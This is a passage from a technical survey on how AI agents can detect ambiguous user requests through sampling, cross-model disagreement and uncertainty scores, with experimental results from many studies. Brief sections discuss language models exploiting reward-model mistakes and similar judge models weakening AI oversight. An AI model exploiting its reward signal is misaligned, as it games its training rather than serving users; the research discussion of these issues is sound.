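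Suppose two completely different interpretations produce two answers each. The second term is then very close to a matrix with a 1 for each pair of answers from the same interpretation and a 0 for every other pair. If the answers match within each interpretation and differ between them, $W_{RR}$ is that same matrix, so subtracting the second term leaves almost nothing. If two answers from the same interpretation conflict, their entry in $W_{RR}$ is 0, so the subtraction leaves about −1. CLUES removes the negative eigenvalues of $S$ and computes the instability score, $H_{R \mid I}$, from the result.

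Taken literally, this last step gives a misleading result when the remainder is near zero. Such a remainder represents pure ambiguity, but the smoothing treats answers with no recorded similarity as all different, so the entropy would be close to its maximum. Support for the score therefore comes more from experiments than from the algebra.

### Results with known interpretations

The main experiment used 109 clinical questions, five models and four temperatures, or 2,180 combinations. It fixed the interpretations in advance and counted an answer as correct only if it fitted the interpretation that produced it. Instability predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.600 for the pooled score. The gains were smaller on AmbigQA (0.627 against 0.550) and SituatedQA (0.641 against 0.567), whose questions depend on time or place.

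Much of the instability score's advantage on the clinical data depends on how strongly CLUES smooths the matrices. At the chosen setting of 10, heavy smoothing makes different answers look alike and weakens the pooled score. At a setting of 2, the pooled score reaches 0.742 and the instability score 0.746. If each score uses its best setting, the gap is 0.023 instead of 0.162. Knowing the interpretation therefore helps less than the larger gap implies, though the instability score is less sensitive to the setting, which is useful when a developer has no labelled data for tuning.

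The table shows how well instability predicted failures at each temperature.

| Model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

A temperature of 1.0 or 1.5 was reasonable for most of the models. The effect of temperature was clearest for Claude. Among its questions with a high pooled score, those with low and high instability had the same accuracy at a temperature of 0.7, but their accuracy differed by 31 percentage points at 1.5. The more random sampling exposed weaknesses that did not show at 0.7. Gemini's figures are very imprecise because it failed on only about 7 to 12 questions at each temperature. Its errors also seemed to be consistent, and no tested temperature revealed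 them.

### Results in deployment

In practice, nobody supplies the interpretations, so a second experiment had a model generate them and scored only the final answer to the original question. Instability no longer predicted errors better than the pooled score. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.687 for the pooled score, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Generated interpretations may be worse than known ones, but the two experiments also defined failure differently. The models were right 95.6% of the time, which left only 95 errors to predict.

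CLUES is meant to guide the agent's next step as well as predict errors. It splits each score at its median, which gives four regimes.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Recommended action | Queries | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 542 | 8 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Clarify the request | 548 | 18 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the output | 550 | 21 | 3.8% |
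| High | High | Clarify and review | 540 | 48 | 8.9% |

The last regime contains 25% of the queries and 51% of the errors, so reviewing it would catch about twice as many errors as reviewing the same number of queries at random. But the pooled score ranked errors at least as well overall, so reviewing the top quarter of queries by that score might catch a similar number.

These tests don't establish the distinctive claim that the regimes show which remedy to use. They measure whether the scores predict wrong answers, not whether people would call the flagged questions ambiguous or whether clarification would have fixed the errors. Splitting at the median also labels half of all queries as highly ambiguous, however clear they are. An agent that asked for clarification in both high-ambiguity regimes would do so for 1,088 queries, 94% of which the models had already answered correctly.

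### Ambiguity that the model can see

"Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has at least two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films can't see the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* therefore distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a given model can produce. With $W(x)$ for the set of correct answers to question $x$, the model's own set is

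$$M(x) = \{\,y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\},$$

where in practice the probability has to be more than negligible. The paper's method, CircleClar, estimates $M(x)$ by going from an answer to a clarification and back:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers six times, and the system merges equivalent ones.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question to which that answer should be the only correct one. The new question can't include the answer unless the original did.
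3. The model answers the clarified question ten times at a temperature of 0.3.
4. The system keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears at least six times.

The agent should abstain if no candidates remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user if two or more remain. CircleClar treats clarifications that lead to the same answer as equivalent, so it doesn't recommend a question when the reply couldn't change the outcome.

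In request A, the model can turn each candidate outcome into a precise instruction, such as "delete log files older than 30 days", and carry it out reliably. All three candidates pass the test, so the agent asks for clarification. In request B, restating the specification doesn't make the model more reliable. The correct program still appears only about half the time, below the 60% threshold, so no candidate passes and the agent abstains. However, the model might describe a bug as a requirement, such as that the function should fail on an empty list. The buggy program would then pass the test and look like a second interpretation.

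The experiments used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, a hand-corrected set of 100 called AmbigQA-HQ, and 96 text-to-SQL requests from AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions. CircleClar recovered the model's set of answers best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On AmbigQA-HQ with GPT-5.4-mini, its F1 was 74 out of 100, compared with 64 for an adapted version of clarification ensembling. With the stronger GPT-5.5, clarification ensembling scored higher, 78 to 69. Clarification ensembling had some advantage because its answer threshold was tuned for each model and dataset.

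CircleClar was also the best method overall at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for the model. Most of the four alternatives, which included clarification ensembling and INTENT-SIM, scored close to chance. But the labels probably favour CircleClar, because they came from a similar procedure of clarifying the question and answering again. An answer counted as available to a model if the model gave it in at least nine of ten attempts (eight of ten for SQL) when given a clarification from the dataset.

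Judging ambiguity by the interpretations a model can produce creates a bigger problem for an agent, which may act on the wrong interpretation without asking. If the model can produce only the 30-day interpretation of "old", request A has a model ambiguity of one, so this scoring treats going ahead as correct, even though a user who meant 90 days loses files. An agent can detect only model ambiguity by itself, but whether a question would have helped depends on world ambiguity.

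### Commands a robot can't carry out

Whether a request is ambiguous can also depend on what the agent can do. In an example from *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. The request is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee, infeasible for a cleaning robot, and ambiguous for a massage robot, which needs more information.

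CLARA sorts commands into these categories in two steps. It first generates 15 plans, each time choosing different worked examples for the prompt and shuffling the list of objects in the room. If the plans name objects whose word embeddings are far apart, CLARA treats the command as unclear. For unclear commands, it then prompts the model to judge whether the robot can do the task. CLARA classifies the command as infeasible if the answer is no, and as ambiguous if the answer is yes, in which case the robot asks the user a question.

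Park and colleagues tested this on 5,222 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the spread separated clear commands from the rest with an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as three simpler entropy measures. The full system put 71% of commands in the right category, compared with 53% for asking the model to choose among all three categories at once. The full system got 56% right with GPT-3.5 and 45% with a small Llama model.

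CLARA samples plans from the original command and looks for the cause of any disagreement afterwards, so it never measures how much plans vary within one interpretation. It therefore has no category for request B. If an agent is capable of the task but makes mistakes, its plans disagree, the model answers "yes", and the system calls the command ambiguous. Park and colleagues report a similar weakness when the robot needs an object it hasn't seen yet and asks the user for help, even though the command was clear.

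The model can also answer the yes-or-no question wrongly. When the cooking robot was told to clean the kitchen after making a meal, the model judged the task feasible, apparently because the command mentioned cooking. Another command, "Cook something delicious for me," never reached the second step because its spread of 1.22 was just under the threshold of 1.24, so the robot picked up some bacon and started cooking.

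### Interpretations missing from the list

Clarification ensembling, CLUES and CircleClar can compare only the interpretations or answers the model comes up with. Suppose the model lists only the 30-day limit for request A. Every plan then comes from a request that specifies 30 days, so all the plans agree. $I(Y;C)$ and $H(Y \mid C)$ are zero, and the request looks both clear and easy.

Rewriting the request made things worse here, because ten plans sampled from the original wording would have included at least one with a 90-day limit about 97% of the time. An agent that fixes the interpretation should therefore also sample some plans from the unedited request and check whether any of them do something that wouldn't follow from any of the listed interpretations.

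The CircleClar experiments show how often models leave out something they know. The table gives GPT-5.5's recall, which is the average share of its available answers that each method found. GPT-5.5 gave these answers reliably once a clarification from the dataset spelled out the interpretation, so missing knowledge can't explain the gaps.

| Method | AmbigQA-HQ | AmbigQA | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|---|
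| 50 independent samples | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| One list of all plausible answers | 69% | 61% | 56% |
| CircleClar | 68% | 61% | 54% |
| Clarification ensembling | 85% | 83% | 62% |

Drawing 50 answers was the least effective method on all three datasets, despite using far more samples than is practical for most agents. Asking for a list of answers worked better, and asking for interpretations before answers worked better still, although the clarification prompts for AmbigQA included worked examples from that dataset. CircleClar's consistency check can't improve recall because it only removes candidates. Even the best method missed over a third of the available answers on AMBROSIA, whose database queries are closest to an agent's work.

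Better lists could make a large difference. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, replacing the model's clarifications with those in the dataset raised the AUROC on AmbigQA from 0.72 to 0.90, with the same model answering the questions. Giving the model a checklist is one way to improve the list. The CLUES prompt names common ambiguities in epidemiology, such as whether to count patients or records and whether an event must be the first of its kind. A similar checklist for deleting files might cover their age, their location and whether backups exist, but it would help only with the ambiguities its author thought of.

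A longer list can also contain interpretations that no user would have. Even AmbigQA, which was written by people, splits "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" into separate questions about releases in different years. AmbigQA-HQ excludes this question because "latest" has only one answer. On 100 unambiguous questions, a single list from GPT-5.4-mini exactly matched the reference set of answers 59% of the time, and CircleClar's check raised this to 80%.

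Unlikely interpretations distort the ambiguity estimate most when every interpretation on the list gets equal weight. If an alternative has a 1% probability, it should add about 0.06 nats of ambiguity. Giving it the same weight as the obvious interpretation adds 0.69 nats, the same as for a request with two equally likely interpretations.

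## Disagreement among several different models

If a model never produces a plan based on a particular interpretation of the goal, sampling more of its plans won't reveal that interpretation. A model that another company trained on different data might produce such a plan, so an agent can draw its candidate plans from several models instead of one.

Suppose one model's plans always interpret "old" in request A as over 30 days, while 30% of another's use a 90-day limit. Ten plans from the first model will never include the 90-day limit, and ten from the second have about a 3% chance of leaving it out. If there is no evidence about which model is better and the agent picks one at random, the chance of missing the 90-day limit is 51%. Taking five plans from each model cuts this to 17%.

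Splitting the samples between two models can't do worse on average than picking one of the models at random. The chance that the split samples all miss an interpretation is the geometric mean of the two models' chances of missing it when each is used alone, and this never exceeds their ordinary average. The benefit depends on how much the models differ, and there is none if both propose the interpretation equally often.

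### Mutual information across models

The usual score for an ensemble, a group of models given the same input, is the mutual information between the choice of model and the outcome. With $M$ models and $p_m$ for the distribution of model $m$'s plans over clusters,

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

This is the epistemic term in the standard formula, with actual models in place of possible parameter settings. The table shows this calculation for three models and the three interpretations of request A.

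| What the three models do | Pooled entropy | Average entropy within a model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each commits to a different interpretation | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Each gives all three interpretations equal probability | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Two commit to 30 days and one to 90 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| All commit to 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same pooled plans but opposite mutual information scores. In the second row, each model's own plans are split over what "old" means, but the models don't disagree with one another, so the mutual information is zero. An agent that asked the user only when this score was high would delete the files without asking. To detect ambiguity, it should also check the pooled entropy.

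A high score doesn't establish ambiguity either. If three models each write a different bug for request B, they also score 1.10 nats, and models can disagree when several answers are correct. Small samples also inflate the score, as they do when an agent compares interpretations.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure the similarity between answers instead of clustering them. Their epistemic score is the average similarity among one model's answers, minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. They tested it with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation and summaries. Sampling two answers from each of the five models predicted errors better than sampling ten from one model. The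 extra models helped most when the first model's answers agreed with each other, because repeated sampling from that model alone does not reveal errors in this case.

However, the score can fall below zero for an ambiguous request. Suppose similarity is 1 for plans in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. If one model splits 50%, 30% and 20% over the interpretations of "old", and all the others choose its most frequent one, 30 days, its epistemic score is 0.38 − 0.50, or −0.12. The other models' certainty lowers the total uncertainty, even though the first model's split correctly reflects the ambiguity. Hamidieh and colleagues found their score most informative for tasks with one correct answer.

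A second model can also check a plan without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, and treats a high value as a sign of error. The paper also suggests using the measure to pick out "hard or ambiguous" training examples, which puts requests A and B in the same category.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

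If models from different companies failed independently, they would seldom agree on a wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42.3% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had chosen at random.

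In the first collection, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised the rate by roughly 7 percentage points. But accurate models also tended to share errors when they had neither in common. Some of this agreement may come from especially plausible wrong options or from mistakes in the answer key. Plausible wrong options are still a problem for an agent, because adding another model won't expose them.

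Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the measure, called CAPA, compares their observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

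Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option when each draws from its own answer probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. In another experiment, nine models without an answer key judged free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. A second model asked to approve a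 plan may therefore favour the interpretation it would have chosen.

Pairwise comparisons can't show how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of the questions. But if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, with the four patterns equally likely, they are all wrong on 25%, even though each pair's errors are still uncorrelated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

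### How many independent opinions a group provides

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlations into an effective number of independent models. For $k$ models with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between them was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

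"Wrong" here means different from the majority answer among 100 human annotators, so models that shared a reasonable minority interpretation were counted as wrong together. That can't explain the whole result, since the effective number was only 2.67 even on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not reduce shared mistakes much. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims they see, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

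$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If one model in the less correlated pair is also less accurate and accepts 25%, the shared figure rises to 9.5%.

The real results were similar. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 15 models to recognize true claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both classifiers accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

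*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper on numerical estimation, separates random error from error that models share. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations of its estimates from their average were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. Taking more samples from one model therefore removes the random error, but changing models removes only some of the rest.

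These results count more against voting than against using several models to find alternatives. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

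Developers can also choose models that differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, with reductions of 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

### Convergence on open-ended requests

Most of these tests have one correct answer, so they measure shared errors rather than shared interpretations. Open-ended requests are a closer comparison because they allow many good responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 such requests from each of more than 70 models. The average embedding similarity between two different models' responses was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated responses. When asked for a metaphor about time, most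 models wrote that time is a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to the same request share a topic and format, so their similarity scores are high even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but the raw similarities exaggerate it.

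Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new responses from 15 models asked for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. The responses included 36 other comparisons, but most of this variety came from responses that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 responses that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear in any of them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other requests may produce more variety.

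A candidate plan has to follow one interpretation of the goal, so asking one model to list what the user might mean could reveal more alternatives than collecting finished plans from several models.

### Ensembles of learned goals

Sometimes an agent learns its goal from examples instead of instructions. Suppose it has watched a user delete log files, and every deleted file was both over 90 days old and in a folder called "temp". One classifier trained on these examples may learn to delete by age and another by folder. Both fit the examples perfectly, but they disagree about a new file in "temp" that is five days old. Their disagreement shows that the examples don't settle whether to delete that file, so the agent can ask the user.

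Training the same classifier twice may produce the age rule both times. In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn addressed this with DivDis, which trains several classifiers to fit the labelled examples while making their predictions on unlabelled new inputs as independent as possible. A few extra labels then show which classifier learned the intended rule. Because DivDis creates disagreement deliberately, the amount of disagreement no longer measures how plausible the alternatives are.

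Researchers then applied ensembles to reward models, networks trained on people's preferences to score a language model's responses. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained language models against the lowest score in an ensemble, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This made it harder for the language model to exploit one reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that ensembles reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But separate pretraining is expensive. The members of the cheaper ensembles that Ou and colleagues list are all fine-tuned from a single base model, so they probably inherit many of the same gaps.

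Later results suggest that separately developed models share errors here too. When Kohli's nine models chose the better of two responses, as a reward model does, they were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Jiang and colleagues found that six leading reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well for responses on which people disagreed. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. None of these experiments tested whether an agent can use disagreement among learned goals to decide when to question its user.

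### Does cross-model disagreement detect ambiguity?

Few studies have tested whether disagreement among models detects ambiguity as well as error. The most direct evidence comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. They measured disagreement as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This gives 0.14 for a 12-to-1 split and 0.26 for an 11-to-2 split.

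In the seven studies where the students agreed most, average disagreement among the models was 0.075 on texts that the students classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven, it was 0.085 and 0.239. The models therefore tended to disagree about the same texts as the students did. This could still reflect difficulty, since people also make more mistakes on hard texts.

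To test this, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most recent models also agreed more with the students. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions, although two small models did worse with the longer version. An agent could run a similar test by giving all its models the same interpretation of the goal, as it can with a single model.

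Kohli's results are less encouraging. The entropy of the nine models' votes had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the entropy of the human judgements. The models tended to disagree more where people disagreed, but the correlation was too weak for their votes to be a precise measure of ambiguity.

The choice of models affects how much they disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), predictions varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Asking models to imitate different experts produced little variation. Accuracy fell as disagreement among three models rose, but this again relates disagreement to error, not to ambiguous goals.

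Configuration files are closer to an agent's plans than text labels are. *Doc2CI* (2026) had 16 models write the files that specify how a service should build and test software. The researchers then examined 86 requests on which one model's file closely matched the reference file and another's was very different. They attributed only one of these disagreements to a request that allowed several correct configurations. In 18 cases a model's output was broken, in 15 the reference file was unsuitable, and in one more both models' files were valid and differed only in form.

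In the other 51 cases, the models mostly differed in how much they wrote. One produced the short fragment in the reference, while another produced a whole file around it. The researchers class these as differences in completeness. But a user who asks for a setting might want either one line to paste into an existing file or a new file that runs by itself. If that counts as ambiguity, then ambiguity explains up to 60% of the splits instead of 1%. The sample included only extreme differences in similarity to a reference, so neither figure measures how often ordinary disagreement among models comes from an unclear request.

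## When all the samples agree on the wrong interpretation

Comparing plans can reveal an ambiguous goal only if at least one plan differs from the others. In a variant of request A, the model gives the 30-day limit a probability of 99% and the 90-day limit 1%. About 90% of the time, ten sampled plans will all delete the files over 30 days old, and the semantic entropy will be zero. If 60% of the people who send this request mean 30 days and 40% mean 90, those plans are correct for the first group, but for the second the agent deletes files they wanted to keep and gets no warning.

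Drawing more samples barely helps. The agent would need 299 plans for a 95% chance of seeing the 90-day limit even once, and one odd plan among 299 would look like a mistake. Even with unlimited samples, the entropy would be only 0.06 nats, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not on what users want. By Tomov and colleagues' measure, the model's error is about 1.18 nats, much more than the 0.69 for request B.

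A model's samples can all follow one interpretation because it is a strong default, because the model hasn't learned the alternative, or because later training has narrowed the model's outputs.

### A strong default

If most tutorials on cleaning up log files use a 30-day limit, a model trained on them will tend to choose that limit. Conventions in software development can have the same effect. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models each attempt 50 bug reports from Python projects five times. One report was that Astropy, an astronomy library, silently converted a certain kind of array to another type. The correct fix was to remove the four lines that did the conversion. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead added a warning about a future change and left the conversion in place. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way, and none of these patches passed the tests.

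Developers often warn users before they change how a library behaves, so this looks like a strong default. Mehta calls such tasks interpretation traps and counts eight that none of the models ever solved. However, four models can also all fail a task because the bug is hard to fix. Mehta's other evidence is that an agent's five failed patches for a task resemble one another. For GPT-5, their text overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. But two patches for the same bug usually edit the same file, so they would overlap more than unrelated patches even if they followed different interpretations. The runs also used a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely.

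In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was noticeably less consistent in its actions on ambiguous tasks, while the proprietary models remained highly consistent. The paper's consistency measure mostly reflects which tools an agent calls and in what order, so ten runs that call the same deletion tool with different age limits could look almost identical.

### An interpretation the model doesn't know

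In some teams, "old" may mean "from before the last release". A model can't learn a private convention like this from public text, so none of its plans will follow the convention unless it appears in the request or the folder. A model can also lack public knowledge. For example, it may know only one of the *Jungle Book* films.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that entropy cannot detect such gaps because it compares an answer only with the other answers the model might give. Entropy would measure how likely an answer is in the real world only if the training data contained every possible response in the right proportions and the model reproduced those proportions exactly. Neither condition holds. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. Ma and colleagues report that in some question sets, models were wrong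 on nearly half the questions where all their samples agreed.

But a model can also make a confident mistake on a question it otherwise answers correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) started from questions that a model consistently answered correctly, added context such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered wrongly. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had a confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The result held for three measures of confidence, including semantic entropy.

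Some of these mistakes also recurred across contexts. When a Llama model answered trivia questions in two contexts, 27% of the confident mistakes it made in either context occurred in both, compared with 4% for random selections of its mistakes. The words around a question can therefore make a model get questions wrong that it can otherwise answer correctly. They might also make an agent misinterpret a goal it would otherwise interpret correctly, for example if its instructions mention a shortage of disk space, but Simhi and colleagues tested only facts.

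### Training that narrows the outputs

After a base model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and write responses that people prefer. This post-training often makes the model's outputs less varied. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to restore variety, describes post-trained models as concentrating on a few familiar kinds of output, so that repeated samples keep resembling one another.

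Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate responses for post-training. They argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no more useful. With $r_{\text{true}}$ for the real usefulness of response $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model's probability of writing it, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

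where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight of $\beta$. Among responses that are equally useful, the trained model's probabilities then become

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$, except that the change is built into the model. Suppose a base model chooses the three interpretations of "old" 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, so $\gamma$ is 5. After training, the model will choose the 30-day limit 92% of the time at a temperature of 1, as the base model would at 0.2.

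Ambiguous goals fit the condition that the responses are equally useful well. A rater who sees only "delete the old log files" can't know which limit the user had in mind. Competent plans with different limits deserve the same rating, so even a slight preference for the familiar one determines which the rater chooses.

To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated as equally correct. People tended to rate the response with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values depend on the rating scale, so they are evidence for the direction of the bias but not for the size of $\gamma$ in a real model.

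The amount of narrowing varies widely between models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the share of questions on which all the sampled answers fell into one cluster. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the post-trained version. In one family based on Mistral, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example responses, and to 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Tulu-3, which had a different training recipe, ended at only 0.5%.

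Raising the temperature above 1.0 did little to restore variety. In the main experiment, which used 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions whose samples all fell into a single cluster was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5.

Liu clustered the answers by how many pairs of adjacent words they shared. A base model that gives the same answer in ten wordings therefore counts as varied, so some of the measured narrowing may be in wording rather than meaning. Clustering by embeddings raised the figure from 40% to 79%, but embeddings can merge answers that differ in a key fact.

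### How often models repeat a wrong answer

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A wrong answer is self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature 0. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

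Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets. The hidden-state classifiers were trained and tested on data from the same question set.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
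| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. If all the samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. Every other method also did worse on these errors, including classifiers with access to the model's internal state, and this result is more informative.

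A second model helped because the two models seldom made the same mistakes. The larger Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Shared errors are more common on multiple-choice tests, but the definition here is much stricter because both models have to give the same wrong answer in every sample, without a short list of wrong options to choose from.

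*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models changed their answer at least once on a large portion of GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### Wrong facts and misread requests

Most of these experiments are about wrong facts. If a model always gives the wrong year for a treaty, the answer is wrong no matter who asks, and anyone can check it in a reference book. But a plan that deletes every log file over 30 days old may be exactly what one user wanted and a serious mistake for another. The plan needn't contain anything false, so a detector trained to recognize false answers may miss the mistake.

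The rates of repeated factual errors therefore can't be used to estimate how often samples agree on a misinterpretation. The experiment by Richter and Papadakis comes closer to measuring this, because they altered the requests and often found that all of a model's programs shared the same wrong behaviour. But they counted behaviour as wrong if it differed from the original task, and a real user who sent the altered request might have accepted some of those programs.

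Mehta's Astropy case is about a misread request, but it is a single example. The experiments on facts still show that models can consistently produce the same output, and that agreement among samples then does not indicate whether the output is right.

### Scoring the logits

Semantic energy, a score proposed by Ma and colleagues, can still differ between answers when the entropy is zero. It uses the size of the logits, which is lost when a model converts them into probabilities. For example, if only two tokens are possible, logits of 12 and 2 give the first token a probability of 99.995%, and so do logits of 30 and 20. Earlier research found that logits tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training data, so their size may show how familiar a question is.

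For $n$ samples that all fall into one cluster, semantic energy is

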